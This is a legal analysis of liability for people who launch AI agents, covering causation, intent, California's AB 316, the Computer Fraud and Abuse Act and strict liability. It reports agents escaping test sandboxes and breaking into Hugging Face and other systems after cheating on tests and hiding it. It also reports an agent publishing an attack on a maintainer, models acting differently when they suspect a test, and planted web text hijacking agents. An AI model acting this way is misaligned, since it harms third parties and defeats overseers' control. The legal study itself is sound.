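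Whether a later act was foreseeable depends heavily on how precisely a court describes it. Almost anyone could predict that an agent might do something unwelcome, but few could predict which database it would corrupt and how. The Supreme Court of Canada chose an intermediate level of detail in *R v Maybin* (2012). Two brothers knocked a man unconscious in a bar, a bouncer then hit him in the head, and he died. The medical evidence could not establish whose blows had killed him. The court required only that the general nature of the later act and the accompanying risk of harm were foreseeable at the time of the first assault.

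In the shop case, the question is whether a reasonable person, at the time of the launch, would have expected an agent with that task and access to enter other people's systems without permission. The answer can change as knowledge spreads. Now that Anthropic's blackmail tests are public, a launcher will find it harder to claim that no one could have expected harmful shortcuts.

Some foreseeable harms should still fall outside the launcher's responsibility because they are unrelated to the risk the launch created. Suppose the agent lawfully orders leaflets and the delivery van hits a cyclist. Road accidents are foreseeable, and this one would not have happened without the launch. But an accident is no more likely when an agent places the order than when the owner does.

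In *Wallace*, an acid attack left Mark van Dongen paralysed and in unbearable pain, and fifteen months later doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge on the ground that van Dongen's decision and the doctors' acts were free and voluntary. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, holding that a jury could treat those acts as a direct response to his injuries because they were neither random nor unconnected with the attacker's wrongdoing. Academic critics thought that this departed from *Kennedy*, and in 2026 the Court of Appeal named *Wallace* among the decisions that raised doubts about *Kennedy*'s scope. *Wallace* is therefore uncertain authority for any argument about human choices, but a safer guide to acts, like an AI agent's, that were never free in the legal sense.

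The access an owner gives an agent is probably the best evidence of the risk that the launch created. A payment card creates a risk of bad purchases, and an email account creates a risk of false or threatening messages. An owner who provides both, along with a web browser and no limits, creates a wide range of risks. If the owner let the agent read only a single spreadsheet, but it escaped through a flaw that no expert knew about, the owner has a much better claim that the damage was outside the risk.

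These precedents may still be too harsh for a launcher. Pagett, Roberts, the Maybin brothers and Wallace had all done something unlawful to another person before the later act, and judges had little sympathy for the argument that events then went further than expected. In *Maybin*, the court expressly measured foreseeability from the "dangerous and unlawful acts". Starting an agent is usually lawful, so a court might reasonably require a closer connection between the launch and the harm.

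The owner in variant B lacks a guilty mind, and proving causation does not change that. The limits of causation therefore matter more for strict-liability offences and some civil claims, where the prosecutor or claimant has less left to prove after establishing causation.

### When another person intervenes

Different rules apply when a human performs the later act. If the stranger who planted the web page text in variant E wanted passing agents to damage the rival's records, the stranger acted freely and deliberately and knew what the text was for. It should not matter that the stranger had never heard of the owner. If Farquhar's choice was informed even though he did not know what Field wanted, a stranger's choice can be informed without knowledge of the launcher's purposes.

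Under the textbook rule, another person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain whether or not it was foreseeable. An owner who had read about planted instructions and launched the agent anyway would not be the legal cause of the damage, at least in most criminal cases. The stranger who planted the instructions would be the perpetrator, having used the owner's agent as an instrument. This gives an owner a better defence when a criminal hijacks the agent than when the agent goes wrong on its own, even if both risks were equally well known. Owners will have an incentive to blame hijackers, so courts will need records of what the agent read before it acted.

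This answer is harder to apply if the stranger planted the text before the launch, perhaps months earlier. Strictly, the stranger's act is then not a later act, and nothing free and deliberate comes between the launch and the damage. The stranger does not escape responsibility, because an owner who knew nothing about the text made no informed choice to carry it out. But the owner could lose the benefit of the rule merely because the text was old. The better view is that planted text intervenes when the agent reads it, so that two equally careful owners are treated the same. In a civil claim, both the stranger and the owner may have to pay if the owner's duty of care included guarding against such interference.

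When a user deliberately removes the developer's safeguards, the developer is the earlier actor and the user is the intervener. If the user understands what the safeguards prevent and removes them in order to do it, the removal breaks the chain between the developer and the harm, but gives the user no defence. Krook proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails, which would let prosecutors charge the user for the removal without proving that it caused harm.

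Many users, however, switch off a safeguard because it slows them down, with little idea of what it does. Whether their choice is informed may depend on what the developer told them. The lawyers in *Field* discussed a weak swimmer who enters the water because someone has falsely promised to help if anything goes wrong. The promise hides the danger, so the swimmer's choice is not properly informed. A developer that wrongly assures users that an agent will always ask before entering a new system is in a similar position to the person who made the promise, and can hardly rely on the user's decision to launch as fully informed.

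Failing to step in rarely breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused, on religious grounds, a blood transfusion that would have saved her life, but her refusal did not break the chain between the wound and her death. Negligent medical treatment relieves an attacker only if it is so independent of the attack, and so potent in itself, that the attacker's contribution becomes insignificant. By analogy, the stranger in variant E could not escape responsibility on the ground that the owner had ignored an alert. A developer has a somewhat stronger argument than the stranger, because it has attacked nobody and may have designed the agent assuming that someone would watch it.

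The owner cannot use the same failure as a defence for launching the agent. If anything, the failure makes the owner's position worse, as it did for the squatter in *Miller*.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has settled part of this question by statute. The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It therefore covers people who launch an agent as well as developers. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The statute defines AI as any machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which includes agents.

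Legislators acted before the problem arose. The Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 staff analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, though it did find one who had tried. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

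The version of the bill the committee considered contained the bar and no exceptions. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even when it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted version adds a subdivision that addresses these concerns. It lets defendants present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of comparative fault, meaning the share of blame that belongs to another person or entity.

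Suppose that in variant B the rival sues the owner in California. The owner can no longer argue in defense that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable shopkeeper would have expected an agent with this task and this access to break into a database. Both arguments might rely on the same log, which shows that the agent chose the database without prompting. The log is admissible to show what was foreseeable, but the owner may not use it to argue that the agent was responsible instead. A jury may find that distinction difficult to apply.

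The bar does not make launchers automatically liable. The subdivision's wording is slightly odd, because a defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, while the plaintiff has to prove causation in a negligence claim. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. For example, a rival who cannot show that the owner was careless will lose a negligence claim with or without AB 316.

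Comparative fault may be the more important part of the statute in practice. The owner in variant E can blame the stranger, an owner whose agent had poor safeguards can blame the developer, and a developer can blame a user who removed the safeguards. None of them should be able to assign a share of the fault to the agent itself, since that would let them use the barred defence to reduce their liability.

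AB 316 applies only to civil claims. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, confirms this by referring to "civil defendants". In a Californian criminal trial, a launcher can still argue that the agent acted autonomously, and the court will have to assess that argument under the general law of causation.

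## What the launcher intended, knew or could foresee

A prosecutor who has shown that a launch caused a break-in must also prove the launcher's state of mind at the time, unless the offence requires no fault. A goal such as "double my sales this month" is little evidence of that state of mind.

### Degrees of fault

Intention is the most serious degree of fault. People intend a result if they act in order to bring it about, however unlikely they are to succeed, so the owner in variant A intended the break-in. An English jury may also find that a defendant intended an unwanted result if the defendant knew it was virtually certain. The House of Lords required virtual certainty in *R v Woollin* (1998), in which a father killed his baby son by throwing him in a temper. The Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter because the trial judge had told the jury that it was enough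 if he realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. An owner who thinks that an agent might break in somewhere falls well short of the virtual certainty test.

Other offences, including unauthorised access under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, require knowledge, not just suspicion. But courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Just Security describes wilful blindness as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If the owner found the rival's customer list among the agent's files, guessed where it came from, and switched off the activity log before launching the agent again, that would probably be wilful blindness. It would not be wilful blindness if the owner had only given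 up on the log out of boredom.

A person is reckless only if they were aware of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the boys had not been aware of the risk, even though any adult would have seen it.

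Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. Few serious English crimes can be committed through negligence alone, and the main exception, gross negligence manslaughter, requires a death and an exceptionally bad failure of care. The owner in variant B, who never thought of a break-in, was negligent at most. That may matter in a civil claim, but it is not enough for a conviction for unauthorised access.

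English judges once came close to treating what a person should have foreseen as what the person intended. In *DPP v Smith* (1960), a man drove off with a police officer clinging to his car, and the House of Lords allowed the jury to presume that he intended the natural and probable result. *Extended joint criminal enterprise* (2018), a paper on the Supreme Court of Victoria's website, reports that the High Court of Australia refused to follow that decision, calling it "misconceived and wrong". The UK Parliament abolished the presumption in 1967. An English jury may still infer that a risk was so obvious that the defendant must have seen it, but it does not have to. The owner in variant B therefore depends on the jury believing that the owner did not see the risk, and what the owner had read, or had asked the agent beforehand, could be decisive.

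### How specific a warning must be

The owner in variant C had read that agents sometimes break into other people's systems, and launched one anyway. To show recklessness, a prosecutor must first prove that the owner was aware of the kind of risk that the offence concerns. A notice saying AI can make mistakes would make most people think of wrong prices or invented facts. News reports of agents entering other companies' systems describe a risk much closer to the one in the offence, although a shopkeeper might believe that this happens only in laboratory tests. If the owner's log showed that the agent had tried to sign in to the rival's website a week earlier, the owner could hardly deny knowing of the risk.

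American cases discussed in Just Security suggest that warnings about the particular thing that caused the harm matter most. In *People v. Knoller*, Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock. The dogs had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times, and she admitted she was not strong enough to control them. The California Supreme Court held that the murder charge required awareness that she was endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less".

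Prosecutors have done less well against manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money. The jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company but charged the backup driver, whose attention had been on a streaming device. The driver resembles a launcher who has stopped watching an agent, but was in the car specifically to watch the road. A shop owner who launches an agent to handle advertising usually hasn't taken on the task of watching it.

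To be reckless, a person must knowingly take a risk that is also unreasonable. Every motorist knowingly takes some risk of killing someone, so awareness alone is not enough. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against the value of the activity and the ease of avoiding the harm. The owner could confine the agent to the shop's own mailing list and advertising account in a few minutes, so giving it open web access and a set of logins after reading the warnings would be hard to justify. If the owner had confined the agent and it got out anyway, having read the warnings would not make the launch reckless.

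A reckless owner may not have committed a hacking offence in England, because section 1 requires knowledge. Section 3 of the same Act covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or its data. It extends to people who are reckless about the impairment, and it treats causing an act as doing it, which fits launching an agent well. But the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Criminal damage does not cover harm to data alone, because Parliament excluded changes to data that leave the computer physically unharmed. The owner in variant C could therefore be guilty if the agent drove a delivery robot through the rival's window, but not if it wiped the rival's customer records.

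Fraud fits variant C more easily. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person need only know that a statement might be untrue or misleading, provided they are also dishonest and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. An owner who has noticed that the agent invents customer reviews, and lets it continue because the reviews sell the goods, is at real risk of conviction.

### The Morris worm

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) is the leading American decision on a program that did more damage than its author intended. In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) to show how poor network security was. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention or slowing computers down.

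Several copies of the worm on one computer would slow it and eventually crash it, so Morris made the worm check for an existing copy and, if it found one, leave the computer alone. But he worried that other programmers would defeat the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy. He therefore had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that report, but he badly underestimated how often it would check.

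Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. It spread far faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Machines crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost each installation between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

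The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and by doing so damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. He had some support. A Senate report described the offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House committee called it "malicious damage".

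The Second Circuit rejected the argument, mainly because of how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version of the offence put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which it put only before the access. The Senate report also explained that Congress wanted to protect people who accidentally get into someone else's files, and that concern is about access. The government therefore had to prove that Morris meant to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he meant to harm them.

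Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorized access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this argument too, because he had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account.

Morris's release of the worm resembles the launch of an agent in many ways. He acted once, lost control within hours and tried to stop the program too late. But he intended the worm to enter other people's computers, though he didn't expect it to copy itself as much as it did. If the owner in variant A sends an agent to take the rival's list and it also crashes the rival's server, *Morris* is a strong precedent against the owner. In variants B and C, the owner did not intend the entry, so a court following *Morris* would have to acquit.

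### Intent in American hacking law today

Congress has since divided the damage offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, into three. According to the official text on govinfo, the first covers people who knowingly transmit a program or command and so intentionally cause damage. The second covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage. The third covers people whose intentional access causes damage that they neither intended nor recklessly risked. The second and third both require intentional access, but only the second requires recklessness about the damage.

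Orin Kerr, a specialist in computer crime, observed in the *New York University Law Review* that defendants had challenged the mental element only under statutes that also required damage. They admitted knowing that their access was unauthorized but denied wanting to do harm. A federal appeals court rejected this argument from one of them, Sablan, in 1996. A person who launches an AI agent can instead argue that they never intended to access the computer at all.

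The breach of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, raises the question of whether that defence holds. OpenAI was both launcher and developer. In early July 2026 it was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, inside a sandbox (a closed testing environment) that had one indirect link to the outside world. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models got out on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems two days later, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed some days later that its models were responsible.

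Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported testimony given on 30 September by Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to conceal it, and the breach grew out of that effort.

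At the same hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long accounts of the incident. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The comparison shows well that the outward conduct of a crime took place, but it also adds an employee's state of mind, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove in the actual case.

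According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm thinks the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for some of the most serious harms. By contrast, a bill planned by Senators Hawley and Murphy would, among other things, make users liable for reckless deployment.

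Prosecuting the company does not avoid the problem of proving intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* considers a small securities firm whose agent trades when the human traders are away. Under American law, the firm's guilt depends on whether specific employees had wrongful intent, and if the agent breaks the law overnight, possibly no employee did.

Cohen and her colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to outside networks could be reckless, and they point to the CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage. Their description of OpenAI's conduct as reckless is plausible, but recklessness in that offence concerns the damage, and the prosecutor must first prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without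 authorization. OpenAI's staff meant the models to attack targets in a test that the company had set up.

The two precedents they cite, *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), both involved defendants who intended to enter the computer in question, so neither addresses a defendant who did not. In *Bowen*, a federal court allowed a claim to proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system, but Porsche had meant to reach the car.

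Johnson reports that, under their own guidance, federal prosecutors are also expected to show that the accused knew, when acting, which facts made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge for these incidents under the present statute. In a June 2026 executive order, the president directed the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI, but the order targets people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, and a president cannot remove the intent requirement by order.

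*Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?* (Marcus, 2026) reports the Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout's view that too many people treat repeated evidence of lawbreaking as beyond the reach of current law. She pointed out that investigators normally start with evidence of a crime and then find out what happened. This is a fair criticism of confident claims that nobody at a company intended what happened. An internal message in which an engineer predicted the escape, or said it would be interesting to see one, could completely change the legal position.

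Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, made the bolder argument to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do, so a further incident would be "at a minimum knowing". Repeated incidents do show that a launcher knew what agents are capable of, which may be enough for recklessness. But the CFAA's access offences require something much closer to knowing that this particular agent will enter this particular computer without permission than to knowing that agents sometimes break into computers.

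Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, the names of those who approved it, and the risk assessment. They say such a record can be an effective defence to an allegation of recklessness. It can also help the prosecution, because a written risk assessment proves that the company knew of the risk. Its value as a defence depends on whether the precautions it describes were adequate.

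### Crimes beyond the plan

A launcher may have a criminal plan that the agent then exceeds, for example by adding blackmail to the theft of a customer list. Since February 2016, foreseeing that an accomplice might commit a further crime has not been enough for guilt of that crime in English law. People often state the old rule, which followed the Privy Council's 1984 decision in *Chan Wing-Siu*, as if it still applied.

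The UK Supreme Court explained the old rule in *R v Jogee*. If two people set out to commit one crime and one of them then committed a different crime, the other was also guilty of it if they had foreseen that it might happen and carried on, even if they had not intended it. Jogee had shouted encouragement to his friend Hirsi, who stabbed a man to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use a knife with intent to do serious harm.

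The court unanimously held that the law had gone wrong. According to its press summary (UK Supreme Court, 2016), foresight is "simply evidence (albeit sometimes strong evidence)" of an intention to assist or encourage. A jury later convicted Jogee of manslaughter.

Australia kept a similar rule. In *Miller v The Queen*, decided six months after *Jogee*, a man named Betts had stabbed someone to death in a fight, and a jury had convicted him and three of his companions of murder. The three companions won their appeals, but the court declined to abandon the rule, according to the High Court of Australia's *Miller v The Queen* (2016) summary. Beatrice Krebs's case note *Accessory Liability* (2017) explains that a person in Australia can still be guilty of murder if they join an agreement to commit a crime, foresee that a companion might kill with murderous intent, and continue to take part. Justice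 Gageler dissented, writing that the problem the rule had created was "one of over-criminalisation" (quoted in the University of Melbourne's *Miller v The Queen; Smith v The Queen; Presley v DPP (SA)*).

Neither rule applies directly to someone who launches an agent alone, because both concern the crimes of a human companion. The Australian rule also requires an agreement to commit a crime, and software cannot be a party to one. Even if software could be, the rule would not cover the owner in variant C, because the original plan, to sell more goods, was lawful. *Jogee* is still useful by analogy. If foreseeing a possible murder does not make an English robber a murderer, it would be strange to treat a shopkeeper who foresaw a possible break-in as having intended it.

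The Supreme Court also said in *Jogee* that an intention can be conditional. Bank robbers who carry guns may hope that nobody resists and still intend to shoot if someone does. Similarly, an owner who gives an agent the vague goal of doubling sales might prefer that it use advertising but want it to take the rival's customer list if advertising fails. That owner conditionally intends the break-in and belongs in variant A. The owner in variant C runs a risk that they would rather not run. Both might type the same instruction, so telling them apart would require other evidence, such as an added "I don't care how".

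### Evidence on what launchers can foresee

Experiments suggest that people who give a machine a vague goal do not always do so innocently. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In most of the studies, participants saw the roll of a die and reported the number. Higher numbers earned more money, which gave them a temptation to lie. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing its training data, or setting a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

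About 95% of the people who reported die rolls themselves were honest, compared with roughly 75% of those who wrote rules and between 12% and 16% of those who only set a goal. A rule such as "report a six whenever the die shows a one" is an explicit instruction to lie, while people who set a goal by turning a dial towards profit can get the same result without giving such an instruction.

A prosecutor could use these results to argue that someone who sets a profit goal may be well aware of how the machine will meet it. The argument is weaker in the shop case because a shop has many lawful ways to sell more, while the machine in the experiment could raise the payout only by misreporting the die. The experiment also involved small sums and no risk of prosecution. The researchers also found that language models were much more likely than human assistants to carry out fully dishonest instructions,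 and that the most effective safeguard was for the user's prompt to explicitly ban cheating in the particular task. An owner can add such a ban in one sentence, and leaving it out after reading the warnings would count against the owner in variant C.

Developers have begun to measure how often agents break rules without being told to. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published in November. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

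These percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary launch will end in a violation. Anthropic made escape easier than it should be in practice, which would tend to raise the figures. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and if a model behaves better when it detects a test, its figures will be too low. The comparison between models is more useful to a court, because a launcher who knew these results and still chose Mythos 5 for a sensitive task would have accepted a measured rate about twelve times as high, and would need a good reason for that choice.

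Real incidents may do more than percentages to establish what a reasonable launcher should expect. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own security tests and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic was both the developer and the launcher. According to Cohen and her colleagues, the company blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

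The two companies' states of mind may therefore have differed. OpenAI knew that it had reduced the safeguards and that the sandbox had a link to the outside. If Anthropic's staff believed there was no connection, they were unaware of the risk and at most negligent. An English court applying *R v G* would treat that difference as crucial, even though the outcomes were similar.

An agent belonging to OpenAI also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the company again seems to have been the launcher. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters for foreseeability because other launchers could not learn from the breach before they were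 told about it.

The closest of these incidents to the shop case took place in February 2026 and involved no break-in. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published an article attacking his character. The launcher, a private individual, later came forward anonymously and denied having told the agent to write the article. In the standing instructions that the launcher released, the agent was told to have strong opinions and not to back down. Few people would have predicted that particular article, but someone who writes such instructions and lets an agent publish without review can reasonably expect it to start a quarrel eventually.

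Johnson writes that by October, agents' escapes from test environments had gone from unprecedented to "seemingly routine" within weeks. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see cyber incidents carried out by agents as foreseeable, and will expect companies that use advanced agents to have reasonable protections. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority. A launcher therefore cannot assume that an agent will do no harm because its goal is harmless.

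This evidence should be used with some care against small launchers. Most of the break-ins happened while developers were testing agents' hacking skills, sometimes with safeguards reduced. The incidents make it much harder for AI companies to claim they did not know of the risk. They are weaker evidence that a florist could have foreseen a break-in by an off-the-shelf sales assistant, which has a very different task, at least until similar failures become known in ordinary commercial use.

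### One launch or four hundred

Suppose, for illustration, that each launch carries a 0.5% chance that the agent will break the law. An owner who launches an agent slightly more than once a day would reach 400 launches in a year. If the launches are independent, the chance that none leads to a violation is 0.995^400, or about 13%. The chance of at least one violation is therefore about 87%, and the expected number of violations is two. The same calculation works for any small risk.

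Assuming that violations are independent is a strong assumption, because agents that share a model also share its weaknesses, so their violations may cluster. The 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face breach were about 7% of those launched, but many of them had been exchanging messages, so 7% doesn't measure the separate risk of launching each one. For a given average rate, clustering makes both a year with no violations and a year with many violations more likely.

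Criminal courts usually look at one act at a time. The owner might then be right on each of the 400 mornings that a 0.5% risk was worth taking. But an owner who looked at the whole year would expect about two crimes. If a single setting would have prevented them, it is hard to call the year's conduct reasonable.

Looking only at the practice could lead a court to find intent where there was none. With 2,000 launches, the chance of at least one violation exceeds 99.99%, so a prosecutor might argue under *Woollin* that the owner was virtually certain of a crime and therefore intended it. That would go too far, because it would make a large business a criminal merely for doing often what a small one may do occasionally. A firm that builds bridges for long enough can be almost sure that one of its workers will die, but it does not intend the death, and if it takes proper precautions, it may not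 even be at fault.

Whether a court assesses the risk of each run separately or of all the runs together should not depend on how the owner sets up the agent. One owner might start the agent by pressing a button every morning, while another schedules it once to run every night for a year. The second owner's single voluntary act starts hundreds of runs, and a court judging that act would have to consider the risk of them all. It would be odd to treat the first owner more leniently for starting each run by hand. Parliament has left some room for assessing the runs together, since "act" in section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act includes a series of acts.

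For a particular break-in, it is better to judge the launch that led to it, taking into account everything the owner had learned from earlier launches. On the first morning, the owner in variant B may have had no idea that the agent could enter someone else's system. But if the log recorded an attempt on the fortieth morning and the owner read it, the owner was in the same position as the owner in variant C at the forty-first launch. Like Knoller after thirty incidents with her dogs, the owner could no longer rely on the innocence of the first launch.

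The practice as a whole is a better basis for duties to take precautions, such as limiting access, keeping logs and checking them. A regulator can enforce those duties before anyone is hurt, without proving what the owner was thinking at a particular time. Krook goes further and proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge. Prosecutors would then not have to prove a guilty mind, but some owners who didn't have one would be convicted.

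## Strict-liability offences

English law already has many crimes for which prosecutors need not prove a guilty mind. A driver commits one by driving uninsured, even if they believe they are insured, and a shopkeeper commits one by unknowingly selling unsafe food. These offences matter to launchers because a guilty mind is the hardest element to prove against the owner in variant B, who never imagined that the agent would break the law. The prosecution normally still has to connect the offence to something the defendant did or failed to do.

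### Strict and absolute liability

A strict-liability offence requires no mens rea (guilty mind) for at least one outward element, but may require it for others. In *Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984), the Privy Council held that builders could be guilty of materially departing from approved plans even if they did not know the departure was material.

"Absolute liability" has more than one meaning. Some textbooks use it for offences with no mental element. The Court of Appeal's *Robinson-Pierre v R* (2013) uses it for harsher offences, which people can commit without any act or omission that helped bring about the forbidden situation. The best-known example is *Larsonneur* (1933). The British authorities had ordered a French woman to leave, and she went to Ireland. The police there sent her back in custody, and an English court convicted her of being "found" in the United Kingdom.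 Canadian and Australian lawyers use "absolute" in a third way, for offences to which reasonable care or a reasonable mistake is no defence.

An absolute offence in the Court of Appeal's sense would be the worst kind for a launcher. If Parliament made it a crime to own an agent that enters someone else's computer, the owner would be guilty even if a burglar had started the agent.

### How courts read a silent statute

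Many statutes create an offence without mentioning the defendant's state of mind. Courts then start by presuming that Parliament meant to require mens rea. The leading case is *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Stephanie Sweet let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who, without her knowledge, smoked cannabis there. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in managing premises used for that purpose. The House of Lords quashed the conviction because nothing in the statute clearly ruled out the need for a guilty mind.

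In *Gammon*, Lord Scarman set out the conditions for displacing the presumption. The statute must displace it clearly or by necessary implication, which is harder to show when the offence is "truly criminal" rather than regulatory. The statute must also deal with an issue of social concern, such as public safety, and strict liability must help achieve its purpose by making people more vigilant. The Privy Council had explained this last condition in *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), where it quashed the conviction of a man who had stayed in Singapore in breach of an order that nobody had shown him. It held that there must be something the defendant can do to promote obedience to the law, such as supervising others or improving business methods.

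No court could use this reasoning to turn the hacking offences discussed earlier into strict-liability offences, because the Computer Misuse Act expressly requires knowledge. The main data-protection crime, obtaining personal data without the consent of whoever controls it, also requires knowledge or recklessness under the Data Protection Act 2018. The emails to the rival's customers may break the rules on unsolicited marketing, but the regulator normally enforces those with civil penalties. Strict liability is more likely to affect a launcher through the rules on pollution, food, product safety and advertising.

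### Reasonable care and reasonable mistake

In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), Canada's Supreme Court took a position between requiring a guilty mind and ignoring fault. A city had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and the waste polluted a creek and a river. The court held that for offences of this kind the prosecution need prove only the forbidden act. The defendant can then avoid conviction through a defence of due diligence, by proving on the balance of probabilities that they took all reasonable care.

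Australian courts look at what the defendant believed. In *Proudman v Dayman* (1941), a case about letting an unlicensed person drive, Justice Dixon said that an honest and reasonable belief in facts that would have made the act innocent is generally an excuse. In *He Kaw Teh v The Queen* (1985), where customs officers had found heroin in the false bottom of a traveller's bag, the High Court of Australia required proof of a guilty mind for such a serious crime. For lesser offences to which the defence of mistake applies, it held that the prosecution must disprove the mistake once the defendant points to some evidence of it.

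The owner in variant B would fare differently under these two defences. Australia's federal criminal code requires a defendant who relies on mistake to have considered whether the facts existed, so an owner who never wondered whether the agent's advertisements were true could not use that defence. The Canadian defence depends on care, so an owner who had set up good controls could use it without having thought about the particular thing that went wrong.

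English judges have discussed the Australian approach but have not adopted a general defence of either kind. A defendant in England must rely on a defence in the statute that created the offence. Parliament often provides one. For example, food sellers have a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions.

### Pollution released by a stranger

The House of Lords' *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998) is the most severe English case on what a defendant must have done. Empress kept diesel in a tank in a yard that drained into a river. A low wall around the tank was meant to contain spills, but the company had run a pipe over it to a drum outside, apparently for convenience. The tap had no lock. In March 1995 somebody opened it, and all the diesel ran into the river. The courts never found out who. There had been local opposition to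 the business, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due the next day.

The company was guilty of causing polluting matter to enter the river. Lord Hoffmann held that the prosecution must identify something the defendant did, but that this need not be the immediate cause of the pollution. Keeping a tank full of diesel was enough. The magistrates should then ask whether the defendant's conduct caused the pollution, not whether something else caused it too. If a stranger's act or a natural event was also necessary, they should ask whether it was "a normal fact of life", such as ordinary vandalism, or "something extraordinary", such as a terrorist attack.

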